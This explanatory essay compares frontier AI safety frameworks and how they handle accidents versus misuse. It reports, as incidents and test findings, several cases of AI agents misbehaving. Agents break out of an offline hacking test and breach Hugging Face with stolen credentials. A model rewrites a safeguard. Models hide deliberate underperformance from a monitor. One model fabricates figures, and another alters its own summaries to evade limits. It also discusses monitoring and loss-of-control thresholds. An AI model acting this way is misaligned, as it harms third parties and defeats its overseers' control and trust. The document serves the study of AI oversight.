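Anthropic's sabotage category is a partial exception to the focus on capabilities. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and some ability to act autonomously and covertly. A developer can establish how much access a system has without predicting its behavior, which brings the category closer to Carlucci and colleagues' hazard analyses.

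### The rewrite that OpenAI announced

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework. Constantin reports that the company said the framework, which mostly dated from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible Critical rating as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards throughout training.

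Earlier that month, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* noted that the company first published the framework well before models approached such abilities. According to Help Net Security, the planned update was meant to combine safeguards across training and deployment and take better account of the environments in which models operate. A framework that did this could cover more accidents, since a model may be harmless in one environment and dangerous in another.

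OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the rewrite by the end of November. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra under the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI's *Safety* news page shows no new framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. On 5 November, the company gave another model, GPT-6 Cyber, a Critical rating and released it to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

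On 18 November, OpenAI described a process with a safety review before each stage of a model's use. This process covers some of the same ground, but the April 2025 categories still seem to apply.

### OpenAI's five criteria

In that version, OpenAI explains how it chooses what to track. A capability goes on the main list only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
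- **Measurable:** tests can measure capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** the same outcome was not possible with the tools of 2021, at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm immediately, or there is no feasible way to remedy it.

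OpenAI has published its decisions about categories but not a score for each criterion, so the judgements in this table are inferences from OpenAI's definitions and the evidence about each risk.

| Risk | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Yes | Roughly | Yes | Yes, for novices | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes, against critical systems | Yes, in scale and cost | Yes |
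| Loss of control | Disputed | Only the capability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Everyday malfunction | Yes | Yes, if it is common | Rarely in one event | Partly | Usually not |
| Persuasion | Yes | Partly | Disputed | Partly | Usually not |

Biological misuse meets the criteria even though it is hard to measure. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial left a wide range of effects possible, but testers can identify the steps in making a weapon and check whether a model helps with each one. Cyberattacks are easier to measure. People were attacking computers long before 2021, and the new risk is that a model could let one person carry out many sophisticated attacks cheaply.

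Loss of control easily meets the criteria for severity, novelty and irreversibility. The main obstacle is measurability, partly because OpenAI's wording of that criterion requires "capability evaluations". Even a perfect test of whether a model would try to escape would not meet it. A capability test tracks the danger closely only while the model is too weak to escape.

Everyday malfunctions mainly fail the severity criterion. Most do limited damage that people can repair, but the total could still be large. If agents carried out a billion tasks and one in 1,000 caused $300,000 of damage, the total would be $300 billion. That would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which doesn't require all the damage to come from one event. However, the last criterion would still weigh against tracking this risk, because the losses would build up gradually and the company could respond before they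 reached that total.

OpenAI's original list included persuasion, and the company says only that persuasion does not meet the criteria. Severity is probably the main reason, since OpenAI refers to its definition of severe harm in the same passage. OpenAI also says that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It still bans using its products to manipulate political views, and it still investigates influence operations.

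thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society will have to respond to persuasive AI but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI from tracking it. The company's 2023 Critical threshold described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. Such a model could plausibly cause severe harm, for example by talking staff into switching off a safeguard. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider societal and regulatory matter. That may be reasonable for political advertising, but it is less convincing for a model that manipulates the people supervising it.

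### Why long-range autonomy became a research category

Until 2025, OpenAI had a single category called Model Autonomy. It then divided this into three:

- **AI self-improvement** is the ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable.
- **Long-range autonomy** is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.
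- **Autonomous replication and adaptation** is the ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources, and to commit crimes that together cause severe harm.

Self-improvement remained a "tracked category", which OpenAI tests for whenever it deploys a model that the framework covers. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes tracked categories as established areas with mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards. OpenAI made long-range autonomy and replication "research categories" because it thought their threat models were not yet mature enough. It promises to study these dangers and develop better tests for them.

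OpenAI's research categories also include abilities that do no direct harm but could undermine safeguards against other dangers. Long-range autonomy fits this description well, since working alone for a week is harmful only if the work is harmful. The framework suggests that OpenAI require a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model reaches a High or Critical threshold in any tracked category, but it lists this only as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy.

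The criteria might also exclude self-improvement if applied strictly, since it does no direct harm and OpenAI describes the consequences of rapid progress as hard to predict. OpenAI still tracks it because capabilities might start advancing too quickly for people to oversee, and the necessary research and security would take time to prepare. That is a good reason, but much the same reasoning could apply to long-range autonomy.

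A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. For that threshold, the framework specifically requires tighter security, which protects against theft but not against a misaligned model. In the framework's main table of thresholds, only the High level for cybersecurity specifically requires safeguards against misalignment, and only for large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI reasons that an autonomous model with strong hacking skills could get past the sandboxes and monitoring that the company relies on to control every other risk.

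*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, welcomes this attention to misalignment during internal use, since the earlier version had only one sentence on alignment. But the post points out that the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work.

OpenAI also made nuclear weapons a research category, saying that building one requires classified information and scarce materials, and that nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting. Requiring risks to be measurable can therefore exclude severe misuse as well as accidents.

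### Arguments for a short list

The Frontier Model Forum argues that a framework should cover only the dangers that ordinary risk management can't handle. It looks for four features: the model adds risk compared with existing tools, the harm could be severe and widespread, the path to that harm is credible, and the harm could be sudden or irreversible. These closely match OpenAI's criteria, except that the forum doesn't list measurability. Its approach still depends on testing, because developers have to know when a model crosses a threshold.

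Focusing on measurable dangers has a practical advantage, because a commitment to act on a test score is harder to evade than a promise to be careful. But being untestable doesn't make a danger less important. A developer that focuses on measurable dangers for this reason still needs another way to deal with loss of control, such as limiting what an agent can access.

Severity is a good reason to have a separate process with the power to stop a release. The forum notes that governments also treat some dangers separately. The United Kingdom's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. A company that held every model to the same standard for every possible fault might spend too little effort on the dangers that could kill thousands. Severity therefore justifies leaving out minor malfunctions, but it doesn't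 justify putting misuse ahead of equally severe accidents.

For some kinds of misuse, it is also easier to trace how a model leads to harm. If a model helps a novice with a step in making a biological weapon, analysts can trace the steps from its answer to an attack. How a malfunction causes harm in a hospital or a factory depends on equipment and procedures that the developer may never see. The developer can do more to prevent the first kind of harm because it controls the model's answer.

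Security specialists already had methods for analysing attackers, and the forum says frameworks adapted threat modelling from cybersecurity and national security. Governments broadly agree that the dangers these frameworks cover are serious, and international laws or norms already apply to some of those dangers. By contrast, the forum calls the risks of autonomous behaviour entirely new and says they lack established methods of assessment.

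The forum acknowledges that AI frameworks focus more on misuse than industries such as aviation do. Risk management in those industries mainly tries to prevent unintentional failures. Security precedent helps explain how developers arrived at their lists, but it doesn't show that the lists are complete, because developers could have borrowed from aviation too.

Comparing a model with what already exists also works better for misuse than for accidents. If a rival has released an equally capable model without safeguards, an attacker can use that one, so a second developer's safeguards prevent less harm. OpenAI says it might lower its requirements in this situation if, among other conditions, it publicly admits the change and stays more protective than the rival. The forum warns that repeated adjustments could gradually increase risk. Accidents with a company's own agent are different, because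 a rival's carelessness doesn't make them less likely.

### Critics who want to estimate the whole risk

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer object to relying on a list of foreseeable dangers. The essay is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligent AI, but the three speak only for themselves.

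A review of five safety frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, compares AI development to crossing a minefield. A good plan would avoid the mines that people can detect, improve the detectors and allow for mines that nobody can yet detect. The frameworks were published between December 2023 and March 2025. Most tried to deal with known dangers, but the frameworks made almost no allowance for unknown ones, and none stated how much remaining risk would be acceptable.

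Collman and colleagues' best example is Anthropic's treatment of persuasion. Anthropic said that it didn't understand this danger well enough to include it in its commitments, but in the same policy it promised to make a compelling case that no danger it left out posed a substantial risk. They reply that not understanding a danger is no evidence that it is small. This objection is sound and doesn't depend on their belief that superintelligent AI would probably lead to disaster.

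Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate the total risk, including from dangers nobody has thought of, and to stop if it exceeds the expected benefits. The estimate for unforeseen dangers would be little more than a guess, and Koessler and colleagues thought that even ordinary risk estimates were too unreliable to decide a release. Collman and colleagues answer that a company that continues is already assuming the risk is low enough, and that outsiders can challenge this assumption only if the company publishes it. A published estimate would therefore be useful, even if it were a poor basis for a release threshold.

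They also criticise developers for treating a poor test score as proof that a model lacks an ability. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, published after the version they reviewed, partly addresses this by calling any single test result a lower bound on capability. But the company still has to decide at some point that a model is below a threshold.

### Critics who want ordinary safety engineering

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, thinks AI companies have abandoned methods that already worked. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West contrast these companies with the nuclear industry, where engineers have to show that a system meets limits on risk that society has accepted. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", which means replacing established methods and terms with vaguer ones and deciding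 for themselves how much risk the public should bear. They think talk of speculative existential dangers has helped companies do this.

In an earlier paper on AI risk assessment, Khlaaf proposed that developers define an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. For a self-driving car, these might include certain roads, speeds and weather. Analysts would then look for hazards within those conditions. This approach would make everyday malfunctions a central concern, because analysts would start with what the system does for people and ask how it could hurt them.

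The main difficulty, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, is that a general-purpose model has no single use. Nobody could write an operational design domain for everything people do with a chatbot, but a company can write one for a coding agent with fixed tools and permissions. Khlaaf's proposal therefore suits particular deployments well, and it could supplement a framework's capability thresholds.

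Khlaaf and the MIRI writers disagree about how seriously to take existential risk, but both think AI companies fall short of the standards expected in mature industries. The companies' own safety case proposals suggest they have begun to accept part of this criticism.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, would do more of the safety work outside the model. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), they argue that safety depends largely on the context in which people use a model. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they say deployers and developers should be mainly responsible for preventing accidents. They expect market forces to provide enough incentive in many cases and want safety regulation where they don't. They also think competitive pressure to cut corners differs between industries, so regulators should address it sector by sector.

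On this view, a framework can reasonably leave out AI malfunctions in hospitals, because hospitals and medical regulators are better placed than the developer to prevent them. They know what happens when a diagnosis is wrong and can require a doctor to check the model's diagnoses. They still need the developer to tell them how often and in what circumstances the model fails, since they can't easily find this out themselves.

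The division works less well for accidents at the developer. When an OpenAI agent escapes from a test, no hospital or bank has deployed it, and no sector regulator has approved its use. The developer is also the deployer, so if its framework leaves out this kind of accident, there may be nobody else to assess it beforehand.

### How the law has widened the list

Companies are no longer completely free to choose their categories. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, specifies four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also requires signatories to look for others. Signatories that had dropped persuasion, or never included it, now have to cover it in the form of manipulation.

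However, the code keeps the if-then structure. In the passage that METR reproduces, signatories must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of a model's capabilities. Adding the model's propensities or estimates of risk is optional. A company can therefore follow this rule on loss of control while measuring only its model's capabilities.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess whether their models could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a CBRN weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be a crime such as murder,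 assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

This definition includes some accidents, because a model can evade control without anyone intending harm, but it excludes others. The blackout in Shah and colleagues' power grid example could do more than $1 billion of damage, yet it probably falls outside the definition because the agent that caused it by mistake hasn't escaped control or done anything resembling theft or assault. The comparison with human crimes is also awkward, since theft normally requires intent and nobody can directly observe what a model intends.

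New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, began with a similar definition. The version legislators passed in June 2025 covered the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a CBRN weapon or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The governor and legislators then agreed on amendments that brought the act closer to California's law.

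OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, and keeps it alongside the Preparedness Framework. The governance framework covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its threshold for severe harm includes $1 billion of damage from one incident, compared with hundreds of billions in the Preparedness Framework.

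The legal framework has three tiers for loss of control. At Tier 1, a model can reliably complete complex tasks and shows deception only in narrow situations when someone prompts it. At Tier 2, it is roughly as capable as a human expert on long projects and can reliably evade many kinds of evaluation and monitoring. At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't rule out that it is evading control.

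These tiers grade a model's autonomy and ability to deceive, but do not limit how often it may actually misbehave. OpenAI calls them exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation and thinks monitoring after release may address that danger better than testing before release. The law has made OpenAI's list of dangers longer, but OpenAI still lacks settled thresholds for the additions.

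### A threshold for models that people can monitor

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a different kind of condition, based on shared capability thresholds for every leading developer. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before going beyond each threshold. The criteria at the first threshold would focus on monitorability, meaning how reliably people can monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI says this is because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

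The thresholds would rely partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

*perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)*

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one in three, perplexity falls to 3, so lower perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and would combine it with other evaluations.

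This differs from existing frameworks because the trigger would be general ability rather than a particular dangerous skill. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would have to improve its monitoring even if nobody had worked out how the model might cause harm. That partly answers Collman and colleagues' objection about unforeseen dangers. Monitoring also helps against both misuse and accidents, since people need to see what an agent is doing whether a criminal directed it or it misunderstood its task.

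However, perplexity has serious weaknesses as a shared measure. InfoCom, a Greek technology news site citing TechCrunch, reports that Pachocki accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing the threshold. OpenAI has published its own perplexity figures, but they come from internal code and outsiders can't verify them.

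Developers would also have to agree on how to measure monitorability. A monitor that catches every planted fault may still miss a model that keeps its intentions out of its written reasoning. OpenAI hasn't said what result would be good enough. In an essay on 22 November, Pachocki called on developers to agree on the improvements in monitoring that each threshold would require, according to A News.

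OpenAI has a commercial interest in common rules. It says pausing its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether other companies were following comparable standards. InfoCom reports that the proposal leaves open how to enforce the thresholds and what role governments would play.

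## What the categories lead developers to measure, and what they miss

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, both leading models. The companies' categories only partly overlap, so an ability that requires strict safeguards at one company can cross no threshold at the other. The table compares the main subjects of OpenAI's system card for Astra with the categories in the Anthropic policy that took effect in February.

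| Subject | OpenAI's finding for Astra | Threshold in OpenAI's framework | Category in Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | High | Yes | Chemical and biological weapons |
| Cybersecurity | Critical, the top level | Yes | None |
| AI research | Below High | Yes | Automated research |
| Staying within limits and reporting honestly | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol | No | Sabotage, in part |
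| How well people can monitor the model | Worse than GPT-5.6 Sol | No | No separate category |
| Factual errors | Fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol | No | None |

Under OpenAI's framework, a High or Critical rating can hold up a release until the company has suitable safeguards. No such rule applies to findings about behaviour, monitoring and factual errors.

### Scores that lead to a rating

OpenAI used four tests to judge whether Astra could give novices meaningful help with a known biological weapon. It compared each score with an indicative threshold, which counts as evidence for a rating but doesn't determine it. All four thresholds are based on how human experts performed. On 322 virology questions, for example, the threshold is 31%, about what an expert at the 80th percentile scores, and Astra scored 56%.

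Astra passed three of the four marks, and OpenAI rated it High as a precaution. On questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% mark, partly because its safety training made it refuse many of them. It passed this test only when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, which raised the score to 90%. This is the cautious choice, since an attacker who got past the refusals might also get the answers.

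To test for the Critical level in biology, OpenAI asked Astra to predict the results of laboratory experiments, and the model fell short of all four thresholds. OpenAI set three of those thresholds with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts, and calls them preliminary.

The Critical level in cybersecurity is a description, so OpenAI had to use more judgement. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. In one test, experts supervised Astra but gave it no advice. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of a widely used browser that lacked some protections, and 12 more to break into the official release. The security company Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target in its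 own tests, but OpenAI chose the stricter rating.

OpenAI measures a model's ability to do AI research with test tasks, including 41 real bugs that had taken its researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78% on these bugs, which OpenAI still put below its High threshold. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic relied instead on the pace of its own research, in which it found no sustained doubling.

### Accident findings without a pass mark

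OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary of the Astra card, lists the seven most important points about the launch. Only one mentions a capability threshold, while four others concern unwanted behaviour by the model or people's ability to notice it.

OpenAI tested that behaviour in several ways. When a second model had blocked a risky command, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the decision in 5% of runs and Astra in none. Sol also misreported its coding work four times as often as Astra. In simulated workplace software, with OpenAI's usual instructions on when to ask for approval, Astra caused a bad outcome in 3.0% of cases and Sol in 8.0%.

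OpenAI made these tests deliberately difficult, so the rates don't carry over to ordinary use. Even if they did, the framework gives no way to judge whether 3% is acceptable. In practice the card's standard is a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol. An improvement on Sol is welcome, but Sol is a low standard because agents running it took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

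The replay of staff coding tasks has the same problem. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34 of 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. In one case, a user wanted unreviewed code deployed urgently, and Astra rewrote the safeguard that prevented it. The monitor also flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, something the agents did in July. The framework sets no limit on the number of flags.

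OpenAI told both Sol and Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch such a model reliably. Astra was following instructions, so the result isn't evidence that it underperformed in its own capability tests. But OpenAI uses those tests to rate Astra against its thresholds, and it now has a weaker check on their results. The company says it won't accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new evidence of alignment, but it doesn't specify that limit in the card.

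OpenAI has added a barrier that does concern accidents. Astra models had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before staff could use them widely as coding agents. Later that month, the company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behavior. Accident findings can therefore lead the company to hold back a model, but outsiders can't tell in advance which findings would be enough.

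### How graders scored the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve companies' policies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The team, from the non-profit SaferAI, derived 65 weighted criteria from that practice and scored each company on every criterion, supporting each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons.

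Anthropic got the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The team also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Peer ceiling | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Treating risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |

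Companies could improve their governance quickly by copying one another. Only Anthropic described in detail something close to a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Risk analysis is harder to improve, because even a company that combined the industry's best practices would score only 39%.

Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies scored near zero on looking for unknown risks. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Measures against loss of control were mostly plans for research. This fits the Astra card, where OpenAI set thresholds for known misuse dangers and reported much of the rest without them.

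The team graded only what companies had written, and a company could do more or less than its policy promised. OpenAI's new alignment tests would earn little credit if the company mentioned them only in a system card. The scoring is also partly subjective, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. But outsiders can hold a company to its published commitments, and the study is a fair guide to how little the policies committed companies to in 2025.

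### Six measurement problems from 2024

A year earlier, *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) had examined the first version of Anthropic's policy as a way of measuring risk. Nobody can observe the risk of a catastrophe, so Anthropic inferred it from things it could observe, such as test scores, and assigned the model a safety level. The level is valid if it reflects the real risk, and reliable if different evaluators would arrive at the same one. Kasirzadeh listed six problems, and developers and lawmakers have since dealt with some of them.

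**Several models together.** Anthropic assessed one model at a time, but models that are each below a threshold might exceed it together. OpenAI has begun to test for this. It let Astra use up to 64 helper agents in the hardest hacking assessments. It also built a simulated message board full of improper instructions, which GPT-5.6 Sol followed in 52% of runs and Astra followed in none.

**Indirect causes.** The policy counted only disasters that a model directly caused, so it left out indirect contributions, such as making a conflict between states more likely. California's law now covers a model that materially contributes to a disaster, but only in a few specified ways and in a single incident.

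**Undefined top levels.** Anthropic had not yet said what its higher levels would require. Kasirzadeh feared that this would postpone safeguards to an unspecified future date. OpenAI had the same problem in August 2026, when Astra approached a level for which the company's framework specified no safeguards.

The policy defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, without justifying either figure. OpenAI uses similar figures, but California's law sets the damage threshold at least a hundred times lower, which suggests that these numbers are still conventions.

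Red-teamers can't try every input, and real use may differ from their tests. Kasirzadeh wanted companies to combine red-teaming with formal verification and monitoring in real use. Developers have made progress on monitoring, and OpenAI's replays of real work bring tests closer to ordinary use.

**Accountability for wrong ratings.** Kasirzadeh worried most about a company rating a dangerous model too low. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues say it's unclear what would count as a violation. A company that underestimates a model's danger in good faith might not have violated its framework.

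### How a hacking test became an accident

OpenAI underestimated a model in this way in July 2026, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes what followed. The company was using ExploitGym, the set of hacking challenges, to test what several models could do. Most of the damage came from a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI had never planned to release.

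OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 challenges, and some of those may have had no solution. Agents stuck on these rarely gave up. They were supposed to work alone and offline, but they got onto the internet and found a way to leave messages for one another. They then began looking for answers on other companies' systems.

On 10 July, an OpenAI agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online. Over the next few days, agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one and obtained limited private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI established that its agents were responsible. Meanwhile, agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

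The attack didn't improve the agents' scores. Most of them had already got the answer they needed by cheating. They kept going because they had read that the graders would also check whether they had used the intended method, although OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check.

Nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack, so it was an accident. Shah and colleagues would probably class it as misalignment, because some agents wrote that the attack was arguably unauthorised and carried on anyway. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. One agent stopped because of its doubts, then continued after another agent told it to go ahead, although no person had given permission.

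The conditions that make a misuse test informative also made this accident more likely. Testers remove safeguards, set very hard problems and let the model work on them for a long time to find out what an attacker could achieve. OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards, and the agents that did most of the damage had used an exceptional amount of reasoning. In a later experiment, the company found that a model's tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Tests meant to draw out a model's full abilities therefore need stronger containment than ordinary use does.

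### What earlier tests had predicted

The cybersecurity ratings were only a partial warning. None of the models in the July tests was rated Critical, a level that Astra later became the first OpenAI model to reach. Yet their agents had found and used previously unknown flaws to attack a real company, without anyone directing them.

One reason may be that ratings describe a model, whereas many agents carried out the attack. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a one-in-1,000 chance of escaping its test environment. The chance that at least one will escape is then about 63%. If that agent can tell the others how it escaped, each of their chances is no longer one in 1,000. The usual statistics for rare failures assume that one run doesn't affect the next, and here that assumption would have been badly wrong.

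Results outside the categories had pointed more directly to the danger. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated so often in METR's tests, sometimes by looking for hidden answers, that METR couldn't get a reliable time horizon. In July, agents again looked for hidden answers, this time in another company's computers.

The unreleased model that posted its test results publicly had also shown a warning sign. OpenAI says the model spent an hour finding a flaw in its test environment so that it could post them, where earlier models had given up. This suggested that an old safeguard might depend partly on models not persisting.

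The research model's own history also contained warning signs. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't understand how serious this was. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model and found that attempts to probe the surroundings and contact other agents had become more common as the run went on. The company could have measured both trends before the attack had it looked for them.

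### Whether another category would have helped

Adding loss of control to the framework's main list would probably not have been enough. If the new category had also relied on a capability threshold, OpenAI could have made the same mistake about the model's abilities and left the monitoring off. Tests before release wouldn't have helped either, because the company had no plans to release the model. If staff had tested it with ChatGPT's usual safeguards, they might have found a reassuringly low rate of attacks.

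A category for agents that exceed their task might have done more, because it would have given staff a reason to test how a model reacts to an impossible problem. OpenAI built its honeypot test only after the breach. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the bait in over half of the runs at its highest reasoning setting, so five such runs would have had about a 98% chance of revealing the problem. This danger was easy to measure once somebody had thought of it, but thinking of it is much easier after an attack, and a new category doesn't guarantee that anyone will design the right test.

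Monitoring would have helped however the risk was categorized. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because the company improved its monitors with hindsight. Still, nobody was reading what the agents wrote, and they wrote openly about what they were doing.

OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. But the rule still depends on a judgement about capability, so it could miss a model that staff wrongly placed below Sol. A rule based on access would avoid this by requiring monitoring for any agent that can run code on a shared network.

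OpenAI moved in that direction in October, when it resumed training its most advanced models with no internet access. Business Standard reports that the company had kept a few limited connections after the July breach, for purposes such as logging. OpenAI's AI red team then found weaknesses in almost all of those services. Removing the connections reduces the danger even if developers rate the model incorrectly.

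The existing cybersecurity category did flag the dangerous ability. OpenAI was running ExploitGym because its framework treats hacking as a serious danger, and OpenAI had already warned in that framework that a skilled model could get past sandboxes and monitoring. The category worked better the following month, when OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra after only a few days of worrying test results. The Astra card now lists harmful action by the model itself as one of the two main cybersecurity risks, alongside malicious users.

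This defence is largely right about capability. The accident required hacking skill, and a model without it could have been just as persistent but done little harm. But in July the category led staff to treat the model as a tool to be measured, when they also needed to treat it as a possible intruder. The company had listed the danger but aimed its safeguards for it mostly at customers.

### Other accidents before release

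The breach is strong evidence that harm can come before release, which is the fifth premise of the argument that accidents are harder to assess than misuse. There were other incidents too. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. In the AISI incident, agents acted against outsiders in 10 of 122 runs. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed United States government websites.

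At the AISI figure of about 8%, around 35 runs would have had a 95% chance of showing at least one case, whereas rarer failures can take millions of runs to find. But the test had access to the real internet, so the first case testers saw could also have harmed somebody. More runs would have improved the estimate but caused more harm. Testers can avoid this by simulating the outside world, but the model may notice.

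The reported damage from these accidents was limited, and people were able to stop them. On the Apollo scale, they would count as deviations unless the losses turned out to be far larger. They show that a model can do real harm before release, but not that it can cause a catastrophe then. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", which is reasonable because agents gained administrator access to the company's own systems and outside evidence was needed to fully understand what happened.

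### Incident reports as a measurement

A company can also learn about accidents, including kinds that no category covers, by recording them when they happen. But outsiders usually depend on the company to publish the record. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes a case that OpenAI had not made public. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software developers' wiki, which had received around 20 edits in the previous ten years. They could reconstruct the episode only because the agents had left traces on a public site.

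OpenAI acknowledged the omission and promised rules for reporting such behaviour. It published the rules later in September, along with six reports, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Any employee can now flag a case and ask the company to disclose it, and technical staff decide whether to do so. A report should cover what happened, the harm it did, how staff discovered it and what the company will do about it.

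In one of the six cases, a user asked for earnings figures. The model searched for other people's exposed access keys and used them without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it presented made-up ones as real. In another case, an unreleased model altered the summaries it used to continue its work so that it could disregard its normal limits. OpenAI found 27 instances of this. Neither case comes near the framework's definition of severe harm, so a system that recorded only severe harm would miss both.

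OpenAI warned that the reports don't show how often its models misbehave. The number of published cases depends on several things:

*published cases = uses × failure rate × share noticed × share published*

Suppose two companies each run a million tasks, and their agents misbehave once in every 10,000, so each company has 100 incidents. One company notices half of its incidents and publishes a tenth of those, or 5 reports. The other notices 90% and publishes all 90. The more careful and open company would look 18 times worse, although the agents are equally reliable. If readers or regulators judged companies by the number of reports, companies would have a reason to look less carefully.

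The 27 altered summaries are similarly hard to interpret. The rate would be about one in 370 if the model had written 10,000 summaries, but about one in 370,000 if it had written ten million. OpenAI could turn reports like this into a measurement by stating how many tasks it reviewed and what share of planted cases its monitors catch.

A report can establish that a kind of failure exists and show testers what to look for, even if it doesn't give a rate. AISI built its supply-chain test from real attacks, and OpenAI built its message-board test after the agents in July had used one. Testers can then count failures in a known number of runs to estimate a rate. For instance, the 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 replayed tasks imply a rate between about 0.04% and 0.09%, with 95% confidence, for similar tasks and a monitor like OpenAI's.
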